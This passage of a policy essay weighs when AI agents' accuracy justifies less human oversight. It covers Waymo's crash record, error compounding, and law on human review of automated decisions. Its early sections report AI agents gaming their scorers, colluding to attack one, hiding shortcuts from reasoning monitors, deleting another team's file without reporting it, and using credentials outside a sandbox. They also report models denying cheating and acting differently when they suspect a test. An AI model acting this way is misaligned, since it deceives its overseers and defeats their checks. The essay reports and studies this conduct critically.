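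That motive matters more to the argument from accuracy than stealing some answers would have. Burgess's tally had no means of detecting how its predictions would be checked, and nothing to gain from it. Once a system can study its own scorer, a high score may mean that it does the task well or that it has learned what the scorer accepts, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

It also matters that the agents worked together. Suppose the lending business tested one agent, found it honest and then deployed 50 copies that could message each other. The test would not show what the 50 might do once one found a way to game the score and shared it with the rest. Mistakes that agents copy from each other add up instead of partly cancelling out, as independent mistakes do across a large staff, and every copy's score may rise because they have all learned to game it.

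The incident has limits as evidence. OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an agent running a lending business would attack anyone. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack. The investigators also had to infer motives from transcripts, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

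People who oversee agents often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes how this reasoning can become unreliable, using a training run in which it could affect the model's reward. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

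If the 26 percent rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was behaving better. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the written reasoning had become another proxy that training could optimize too far.

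### Whether more capable models cheat less

A proponent of the argument from accuracy can reply that these are problems of immature systems. A more capable model is better at inferring what people mean, including what they forgot to say. It can infer that someone who wants cinema tickets does not want stolen seats. If it also has the goal of doing what people mean, it will cheat less as it improves.

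Recent figures support part of this reply. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often leading models cheat (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. In one, an agent meant to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, according to a Ukrainian news report (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks.

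Training with rewards does not always make a model follow its grader's preferences. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model what its grader favors and what another authority favors, such as its users or the law, and then checks which it follows. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find a shift towards the grader's preferences.

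Capability alone does not explain the good results. In Gray Swan's comparison, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, both worse than several freely available models. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so how a company trains its models probably matters a great deal. Results were also much worse earlier in the year. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and all five cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked.

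*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published the same month, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Explicit warnings and a list of forbidden methods cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. The models understood the instructions, so a better grasp of people's intentions would not have been enough to stop the cheating.

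The rates also depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan found that both Claude models cheated 4.1 percent of the time. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested them on a different set of tasks, and Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour, so rates may be low partly because models suspect they are being tested. peralice calls these results very tentative.

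Even a low rate of cheating can add up when an agent is given work over a long period. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8 percent of tempting situations, it would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. At 4.1 percent, the chance would be 98 percent. Ordinary work offers fewer temptations than a test designed to tempt the agent, and most cheating would be minor. But InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

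The trend is a good reason to delegate more to the best current models than to those of early 2026. But it does little to reduce the errors in the first part of the problem, because an honest agent that sincerely wants to help will still choose an overrated plan if its estimates are poor, and can still neglect something nobody told it about. None of the evidence for the trend comes from accuracy scores. Kouremetis learned that more than a third of the successes involved cheating because auditors went through 1,518 records of what the models had done. Those successes had counted as correct in the scores.

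## When an AI agent's track record can be relied on

A record of real work is harder to game than a test score, and Waymo's robotaxis probably have the best such record of any autonomous system. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

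| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The case this record makes for removing the human driver is at least as strong as any other record's, so it is a useful standard for judging other AI agents.

### How Waymo built the comparison

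Waymo's crash data come from reports that robotaxi companies must send to the federal road safety agency. The human figures come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road as Waymo's data, which excludes freeways.

Waymo then adjusts the human figures for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a fifth of all human driving is downtown, the human average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.8, because that is how often people would crash if they drove in the same places.

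The company also adjusts for crashes that people never report, which the federal agency estimates at 32 percent of injury crashes. This raises the human crash rate. Without the adjustment, human drivers would have about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer. The airbag figures include no such adjustment.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the record by a different method. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 78 percent too minor to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

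Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 6.71 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues report 0.31 and 1.27. Their analysis covers different years and a different area, and it does not adjust for location or unreported crashes.

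### What critics dispute

The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety, who thinks Waymo needs to drive about a billion miles before anyone can know how its cars affect traffic deaths. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately.

Human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles in the figures that Teoh and colleagues collected. At that rate, a rough calculation gives about five fatal crashes in 220 million miles. Waymo's cars had two in that distance, according to City Journal, a magazine that argues for robotaxis. In one, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from behind. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and then another vehicle struck the motorcyclist. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would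 have two or fewer fatal crashes about one time in seven, so Waymo's lower count could be due to chance. At a billion miles, the same rates would give about 9 fatal crashes for Waymo and 22 for human drivers, and chance would rarely explain a gap that large.

Critics also question whether the average human driver is the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would want to know how Waymo compares with professional drivers. Researchers at Hunter College made that comparison in July 2026 but have since retracted their finding because of discrepancies in New York City's data. They had concluded that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes 1.5 times as often as the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported the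 finding and now has an editor's note explaining the retraction.

City Journal had already identified possible problems in the report. The report counted 16 serious or fatal crashes for the city's professional drivers, 15 of them fatal, which would mean that their serious crashes almost always killed someone. The comparison also included only three Waymo crashes, so it remains unclear how Waymo compares with professional drivers.

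Other objections are more about how large the benefit is than whether it exists. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbag crashes fell by just as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Gizmodo notes that Waymo employees helped write much of the research the company cites, although the papers passed peer review and other researchers can download the data. Koopman adds that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions, so the record gives little evidence of how the cars drive in snowstorms.

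### The freeway bar

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department had seen similar mistakes before, and that these had continued despite the company's corrections.

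Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars kept working on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The car news site Carscoops reported that by the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one for a defect it could not yet fix.

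The figure of 82 percent covers only city streets, so the freeway ban does not contradict it. The ban shows that a very good record on city streets can be uninformative about freeway driving. The regulator also acted on evidence that the crash record leaves out. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zone, so the three cars that drove into it would not have raised the company's crash rate.

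Waymo's cars also built their record under human oversight. A car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote employee, and Waymo partly credits this for its ability to expand safely. The company decides where the cars may go, and it suspended service in San Antonio after a flood swept one away. Regulators can restrict its permit, and recalls require it to address defects across the fleet. Waymo removed the driver, who could have overridden any steering decision, but most other forms of human oversight remain. The record is therefore evidence for removing the driver, but not evidence of how the cars would perform if nobody could restrict or recall them.

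### How general agents compare

Waymo's record is informative because it comes from millions of similar trips in ordinary use. Driving is also a task with clear limits, its worst failures cause visible damage, and researchers can compare those failures with the ones in billions of miles of human driving. Only some of these conditions hold for general AI agents.

AI agents get plenty of real use. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that users handed a whole task to its coding agent in 27 percent of interactions in January 2025 and 39 percent that August. But nobody automatically learns how those tasks went. Drivers know when they have collided, but a user may be satisfied with an agent's work without knowing that it deleted the wrong record or misreported what it did.

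Users' memories are a poor guide to how often an agent has failed. When Mittal and colleagues asked experienced users about failures, the users recognised more after reading concrete examples than they had recalled unprompted. There has been very little research on one of the failures they reported most often, in which an agent keeps running without making progress. Mittal and colleagues also describe work by Pochampally and others, in which users often regretted delegating a task because the agent had exceeded its authority, even though they rated the final result a success. Those cases would count as successes in a log of completed tasks.

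A full list of failures is little use for judging reliability without a count of the attempts. Teoh and colleagues found 64 reportable driverless crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise, but they could not work out which company crashed more often per mile because only Waymo published adequate mileage. Complaints about AI agents are similarly hard to interpret when nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed.

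Similar trials are common in some kinds of agent work, such as the lending agent's letters to late payers, and very rare in others, such as its yearly strategy. Success with letters is weak evidence about strategy, much as safe driving in Phoenix is weak evidence about driving in snow.

An agent that runs a business can also go wrong in far more ways than a self-driving car. The car can usually slow down and stop in a situation it can't handle, though that is more dangerous on a freeway. The agent's owners have no record of human performance comparable to the 222 billion miles of human driving in the insurance institute's study.

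### How errors add up over a long task

Many agents work through long chains of steps, and a high success rate on each step can still mean that most tasks fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability

*p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to get 99.9 percent of steps right.

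This calculation assumes that every error ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that it finishes with none left is

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Errors that the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps with no error left |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors leaves as few uncorrected as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Waymo's cars make a huge number of small decisions on every trip, yet have an injury crash only about once every 1.5 million miles. Part of the reason must be that a car that drifts slightly in its lane can detect the drift and steer back immediately.

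An agent can repair only the errors it notices and can undo. Rerunning a failed program may fix it, but a letter that threatens the wrong customer with court can't be unsent. Suppose that 0.9 percent of an agent's steps contain an error it can repair and 0.1 percent contain one it can't. Even if it makes every possible repair, it has about a 10 percent chance of leaving at least one lasting error in 100 steps and about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Its owners may still see a very high completion rate, because the remaining errors are the ones the agent didn't notice.

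In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for this kind of compounding in METR's tests of AI agents. He found that the results fit fairly well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours will complete 80 percent of those that take about two and a half hours, but reaches 99 percent only on those that take about seven minutes. Ord studied AI models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may recover from errors better. His result still explains why the longest task an agent has finished is a poor guide to what its owners can leave it to do alone.

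### Agents with the same average score

Two agents can have the same average accuracy and differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. Another always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth. Both are right 90 percent of the time on an even mix of tasks. But if their owners pick one kind of task at random and assign it eight times, the first agent has a 43 percent chance of succeeding all eight times, and the second has a 90 percent chance.

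The second agent is much easier to use safely, because its owners can find out which task it fails and give that task to someone else. They can't predict the first agent's failures, so they must either check everything or accept that a tenth of the work will be wrong.

Yao and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in 2024 with *τ-bench*, a test in which agents dealt with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They gave an agent the same task several times and counted how often it succeeded on every attempt. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at less than a quarter of the shop tasks. GPT-4o is long obsolete, but the measure is still useful. A bank that handles the same request from thousands of customers needs to know whether its agent will treat them alike, which an average success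 rate doesn't show.

### New versions and identical copies

A track record is evidence about the software version that produced it. Waymo nevertheless combines the results of all its software releases. It argues that researchers routinely do the same for other safety technology, and that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. Combining them seems reasonable, since about four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later and the task has changed little. Waymo also tests each release before using it, and does not rely on the old record to show that new software is safe.

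AI companies replace general models every few months, and a new model can behave very differently from the last. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Help Net Security reported that month that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. An earlier version, Mythos 5, had done so in 39 percent. Anyone who judged the new model by the old one's record would have expected about twelve times as much of this behaviour. This change was an improvement, but an owner whose agent switches to a new model overnight can't assume that the next change will be too.

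Companies also run many copies of one model at once. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan officers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of falling for a new kind of fraud. The bank can expect about 10 of them to fall for it, and almost certainly no more than 25. If 1,000 copies of one agent do the work instead, with the same 1 percent chance, and all react in the same way, there is a 99 percent chance that none falls for it and a 1 percent chance that all do. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but only the second could ruin the bank, and the agents would have a perfect record until that happened.

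Real copies do not behave identically, because they see different documents and their answers vary somewhat at random. Statisticians describe the cases in between with the correlation ρ between the errors of any two copies. A record of *n* cases then gives about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. A company could therefore collect an impressive number of successes in one week and still know very little about how its agents will handle something new. Successes spread over many months and kinds of customer are worth more.

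The three cars that drove into the same construction zone on Route 101 may be a small example of a shared failure, since they presumably ran the same or very similar software. Shared software also lets a company that finds the cause correct every car at once, which no one can do with a thousand human drivers. Whether it makes the fleet safer overall depends on whether someone notices the fault before it does much harm.

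### Models that suspect a test

Records of real use are slow to build and soon out of date, so companies rely heavily on tests to decide whether a new model is safe. These tests are informative if the model behaves as it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

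A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed what it does. Tests are often artificial, and a capable model may notice an invented-looking email address as it would any other oddity. But peralice's experiments with a related model, Fable 5.2, suggest that suspicion can affect behaviour.

The 96 percent figure matters mainly because it leaves few cases for comparison. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests and the model says in 960 of them that it may be being tested. Even if it behaves perfectly in the other 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in similar cases could be as high as 7 percent. Those 40 cases may also be unusual, for example because they offered less temptation. In some of them, the model may also have been influenced by a suspicion of being tested that it didn't write down.

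For the same reason, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox tests is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in tests, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use. Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 percent, and recent Claude models other than Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion less often.

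Test awareness can also cause the opposite problem, where a model that has been given thousands of artificial situations might mistake a real one for a test and treat a customer's money as make-believe. A laboratory could look for both problems by rebuilding its tests from records of real work, then comparing the model's behavior with and without signs of a test.

The owners of the lending business could rely less on tests if they let the agent build its record at work, with limited powers. Waymo similarly moved from closed courses to supervised driving on public roads before it carried passengers without a driver. The agent could start by writing to late payers, with a cap on what it may offer them, and later set interest rates within a narrow range. The owners would need to check a sample of its work themselves and repeat some of those checks whenever the model changed. They would also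 need a separate track record for each new power, because an agent that handles $1,000 well may not handle $10 million well.

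## Who answers for a delegated decision and how it can be contested

An agent that earns wider powers through a good record will still make mistakes, and someone has to help the people affected. Suppose officials at a benefits agency decide a million claims a year and get 20,000 wrong, while an AI system would get only 1,000 wrong. The agency has a good reason to use the system, but those 1,000 people still need to find out what went wrong, get someone to review the decision and recover their money. The seventh claim in the argument from accuracy, that oversight provides only accuracy, omits this work.

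### What an accurate system leaves undone

| Function | What it requires | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The real grounds for the decision, in terms the person can check | The agency, which can use software |
| Hearing an appeal | Power to consider new evidence and change the result | The agency or a court, with a person deciding requests for exceptions |
| Correcting a wrong | Power to repay money and fix the record | The agency |
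| Accepting liability | Money to pay damages, and an office-holder who answers for the mistake | The agency, or the company that supplies the system |
| Choosing between values | Public authority | Legislators or officials, usually once, in a general rule |

Most of these functions need a responsible institution, but not a human decision-maker in every case. An agency can use software to inform an applicant that it refused her because its file shows an income of €45,000, and she can reply that the income belongs to someone with the same name. If the letter states only that her score was too low, she has nothing to dispute. A language model could write a much more persuasive letter, but the letter would help her only if it gave the grounds that actually led to the refusal.

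A second AI system might also handle her appeal well, by comparing her payslips with the file. Running the first system again on the same file would repeat the mistake. The case for human review is stronger when an applicant accepts the facts but asks for an exception, for example because she missed a deadline while in hospital. Somebody then has to decide whether enforcing the deadline would serve its purpose, and no recorded outcome will show whether that decision was right.

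The agency must also decide how many honest families it is willing to refuse to stop one fraudulent claim. As with the bank's cut-off for lending, greater accuracy does not settle this. People with public authority must make that choice, though they can write it into law and let software apply it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, often in advance, and parents pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid all of their own share. Suppose a mother received €10,000 and owed the nursery another €1,500, but had receipts for only €1,400. She would have had to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed only a small part of it.

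In 2013 the authority began using a predictive model to choose which claims to check. According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the authority wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. The country's data protection authority later found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality.

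Wang and colleagues write that the parents had no recourse, even though many of the decisions rested on incorrect data. Parents could formally object and then go to court, but many could not find out which documents the authority thought were missing. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, also accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a parent who proved she had made only a small mistake could still lose.

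A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding that law. The government resigned the following month.

People were involved at every stage of the scandal, although Wang and colleagues use it as an example of an automated system that people could not contest. Amnesty International found in 2021 that an official reviewed the claims the model selected without learning why they were selected. Judges then heard the appeals. A model that was better at finding parents with incomplete paperwork would have ruined more of them under the same rule. The case is therefore weak evidence for putting a person in the loop, and much stronger evidence for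 giving people reasons they can check and an appeal that can succeed.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

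A bank may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even if an officer signs every refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that Article 22 does not define how good a human review must be. Some regulators warn in their guidance that a review by someone who almost always agrees with the system may not count.

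Many other governments have endorsed something similar. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, as well as the EU. Most of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, so a refused applicant may have nothing to enforce.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, by which Binns means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. This argument does not depend on people being more accurate.

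Suppose a man explains that he missed his loan payments while his wife was dying. If the bank's files record bereavements, its model can account for his only by using what other bereaved borrowers did. Their behaviour is a sensible basis for predicting whether he will repay a new loan, but whether he deserves blame for missing payments on the old one depends on his own reasons, not on what other people did.

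The distinction matters most in criminal punishment. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that making risk scores fairer or more accurate would not solve their main ethical problem, because sentencing by prediction infringes the right to be treated as an individual. The theory of punishment that Sabera considers most compatible with this right forbids the state to punish people more than they deserve. Someone who will certainly commit another crime does not yet deserve punishment for it, so even a perfectly accurate score would be the wrong basis for a longer sentence. The argument is weaker against using a score to decide who gets help after prison.

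People generalise too, which is a difficulty for Binns. When a loan officer believes the widower, the officer probably has other widowers in mind. Binns also recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that people may get unequal access to human judgment. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 100 applicants in a rich district and 100 in a poor one. If 60 of the first group appeal but only 20 of the second, and half of the appeals in each group succeed, the bank will correct 30 refusals in the rich district and 10 in the poor one.

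### Huq's case against the right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers the main arguments for such a right and concludes that none of them supports it in general. Because people already design and train every system, Huq takes the right to mean human judgment after the system has classified someone.

People often make more mistakes than the system would, so requiring a human decision may not improve accuracy. It may not protect a claimant's dignity either, since she may find it more humiliating to have a hurried official pick over her failings than to deal with software that does not judge her. People may also hope for mercy from a human, but Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

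The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one person looked into it. Huq accepts that this was a serious wrong, but he objects to judging a right by the cases in which it would help. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and one study found that drawing a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

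Huq's objection is convincing against reviewing every case, but less so against hearing appeals. Suppose the benefits agency's system refuses 100,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. Suppose also that reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 2 percent of the right ones.

| | Claims reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 100,000 | 400 | 1,990 |
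| Appeals only, 300 of them from people wrongly refused | 1,000 | 240 | 14 |

The same reviewers add 1,590 mistakes in the first case and remove 226 in the second, because people who know their file is wrong are more likely to appeal. The result would be worse if most of those who appealed had weak cases and reviewers were easy to persuade. In this example, 200 people never appeal, and an agency could look for them by auditing a sample of refusals.

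Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. This right would have given Taylor a claim against whoever ran the faulty check, but it would not have helped a Dutch parent whose file was correct and who objected only to the rule.

Huq also considers machine decisions unsuitable for questions with an ethical or other normative element, including many that courts decide. He bases this limit on what the technology can do. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, notes that AI has changed dramatically since he wrote. A current language model can read an appeal and discuss the ethical issues in it. If the limit is technical, it may keep shrinking. A limit based on public authority would not shrink in the same way, because voters could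 not dismiss an AI system they disagreed with, even if it weighed fraud against hardship as wisely as any minister.

### When a prediction is a fair basis for a decision

Wang and colleagues ask when an institution may treat someone according to a forecast. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. In their hypothetical example, a state drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10 percent more of them. But a teenager it refuses cannot find out what in her life raised her predicted risk, so she has no effective way to appeal.

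The researchers looked at eight real systems, including COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and the lender Upstart's credit model. They checked each for seven flaws, such as a poor proxy, unreliable predictions and a lack of ways to contest decisions, and found at least some evidence of all seven in every system. They conclude that institutions should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer.

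The evidence is less uniform than this suggests. Wang and colleagues chose especially consequential systems, and much of the evidence about them is partial or comes from similar systems. Most of the seven flaws are failures to deliver the accuracy, fairness or efficiency that developers promise, so a system that delivered all three would escape much of the criticism. It would still need a way for people to contest its decisions and a public body entitled to set its goals. Wang and colleagues note that a court that buys a risk score is in effect letting a private company make policy.

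They require a stronger justification when the decision maker is a government rather than a company, when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden such as detention rather than denying an opportunity such as a job, and when people cannot go elsewhere. All four conditions apply to the Dutch system, in which a state with no competitors imposed crushing debts, and the system fails this stricter test. A small bank's refusal to lend is easier to justify as long as other banks use different models.

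Wang and colleagues also argue that a proper appeals process would cancel much of the saving from automation. That depends on how many people appeal. If the benefits agency's 1,000 appeals took three hours each, two full-time reviewers could nearly handle them, a small cost for an agency that decides a million claims. Explaining a complicated model to everyone the agency refuses could cost far more, so a simpler model might be the better choice, even if it were slightly less accurate.

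### Reviewers who take the blame

Rules that require a human reviewer can also protect bad systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policies, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. Green uses "human oversight" to mean case review, in which a person exercises judgment when an algorithm produces a result. The evidence he collects suggests that people do this badly. Explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and training reduces but doesn't eliminate their tendency to defer to a machine.

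Green's more original argument is that these rules make flawed algorithms acceptable to the public and to courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green observes, a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless. If the court did not trust the score, relying on a judge's discretion was a poor remedy.

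A reviewer can also be blamed for a system's error. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but punishing him did nothing to prevent the system from making another false match.

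The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they misunderstood. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors rather than on how automation had left them out of practice and confused.

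Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could put referees' names on unfair rulings they had barely had time to check. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence and draft a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. This was meant to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that rate, a referee could sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day. If the tool got one in a hundred wrong, she would have to catch about one mistake a day. The state would investigate each disagreement between the referee and the tool, which is a good way to find the tool's faults but also makes signing easier than revising.

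Green's criticism does not apply to every function of oversight. An institution can pay compensation and publish its reasons without pretending that a hurried reviewer checked each case. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it. But his findings do mean that a reviewer's signature is poor evidence that anyone is responsible. The reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to refuse, and those who chose the system should remain liable for faults the reviewer could not have found.

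### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to give reviewers some of these powers. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

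These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

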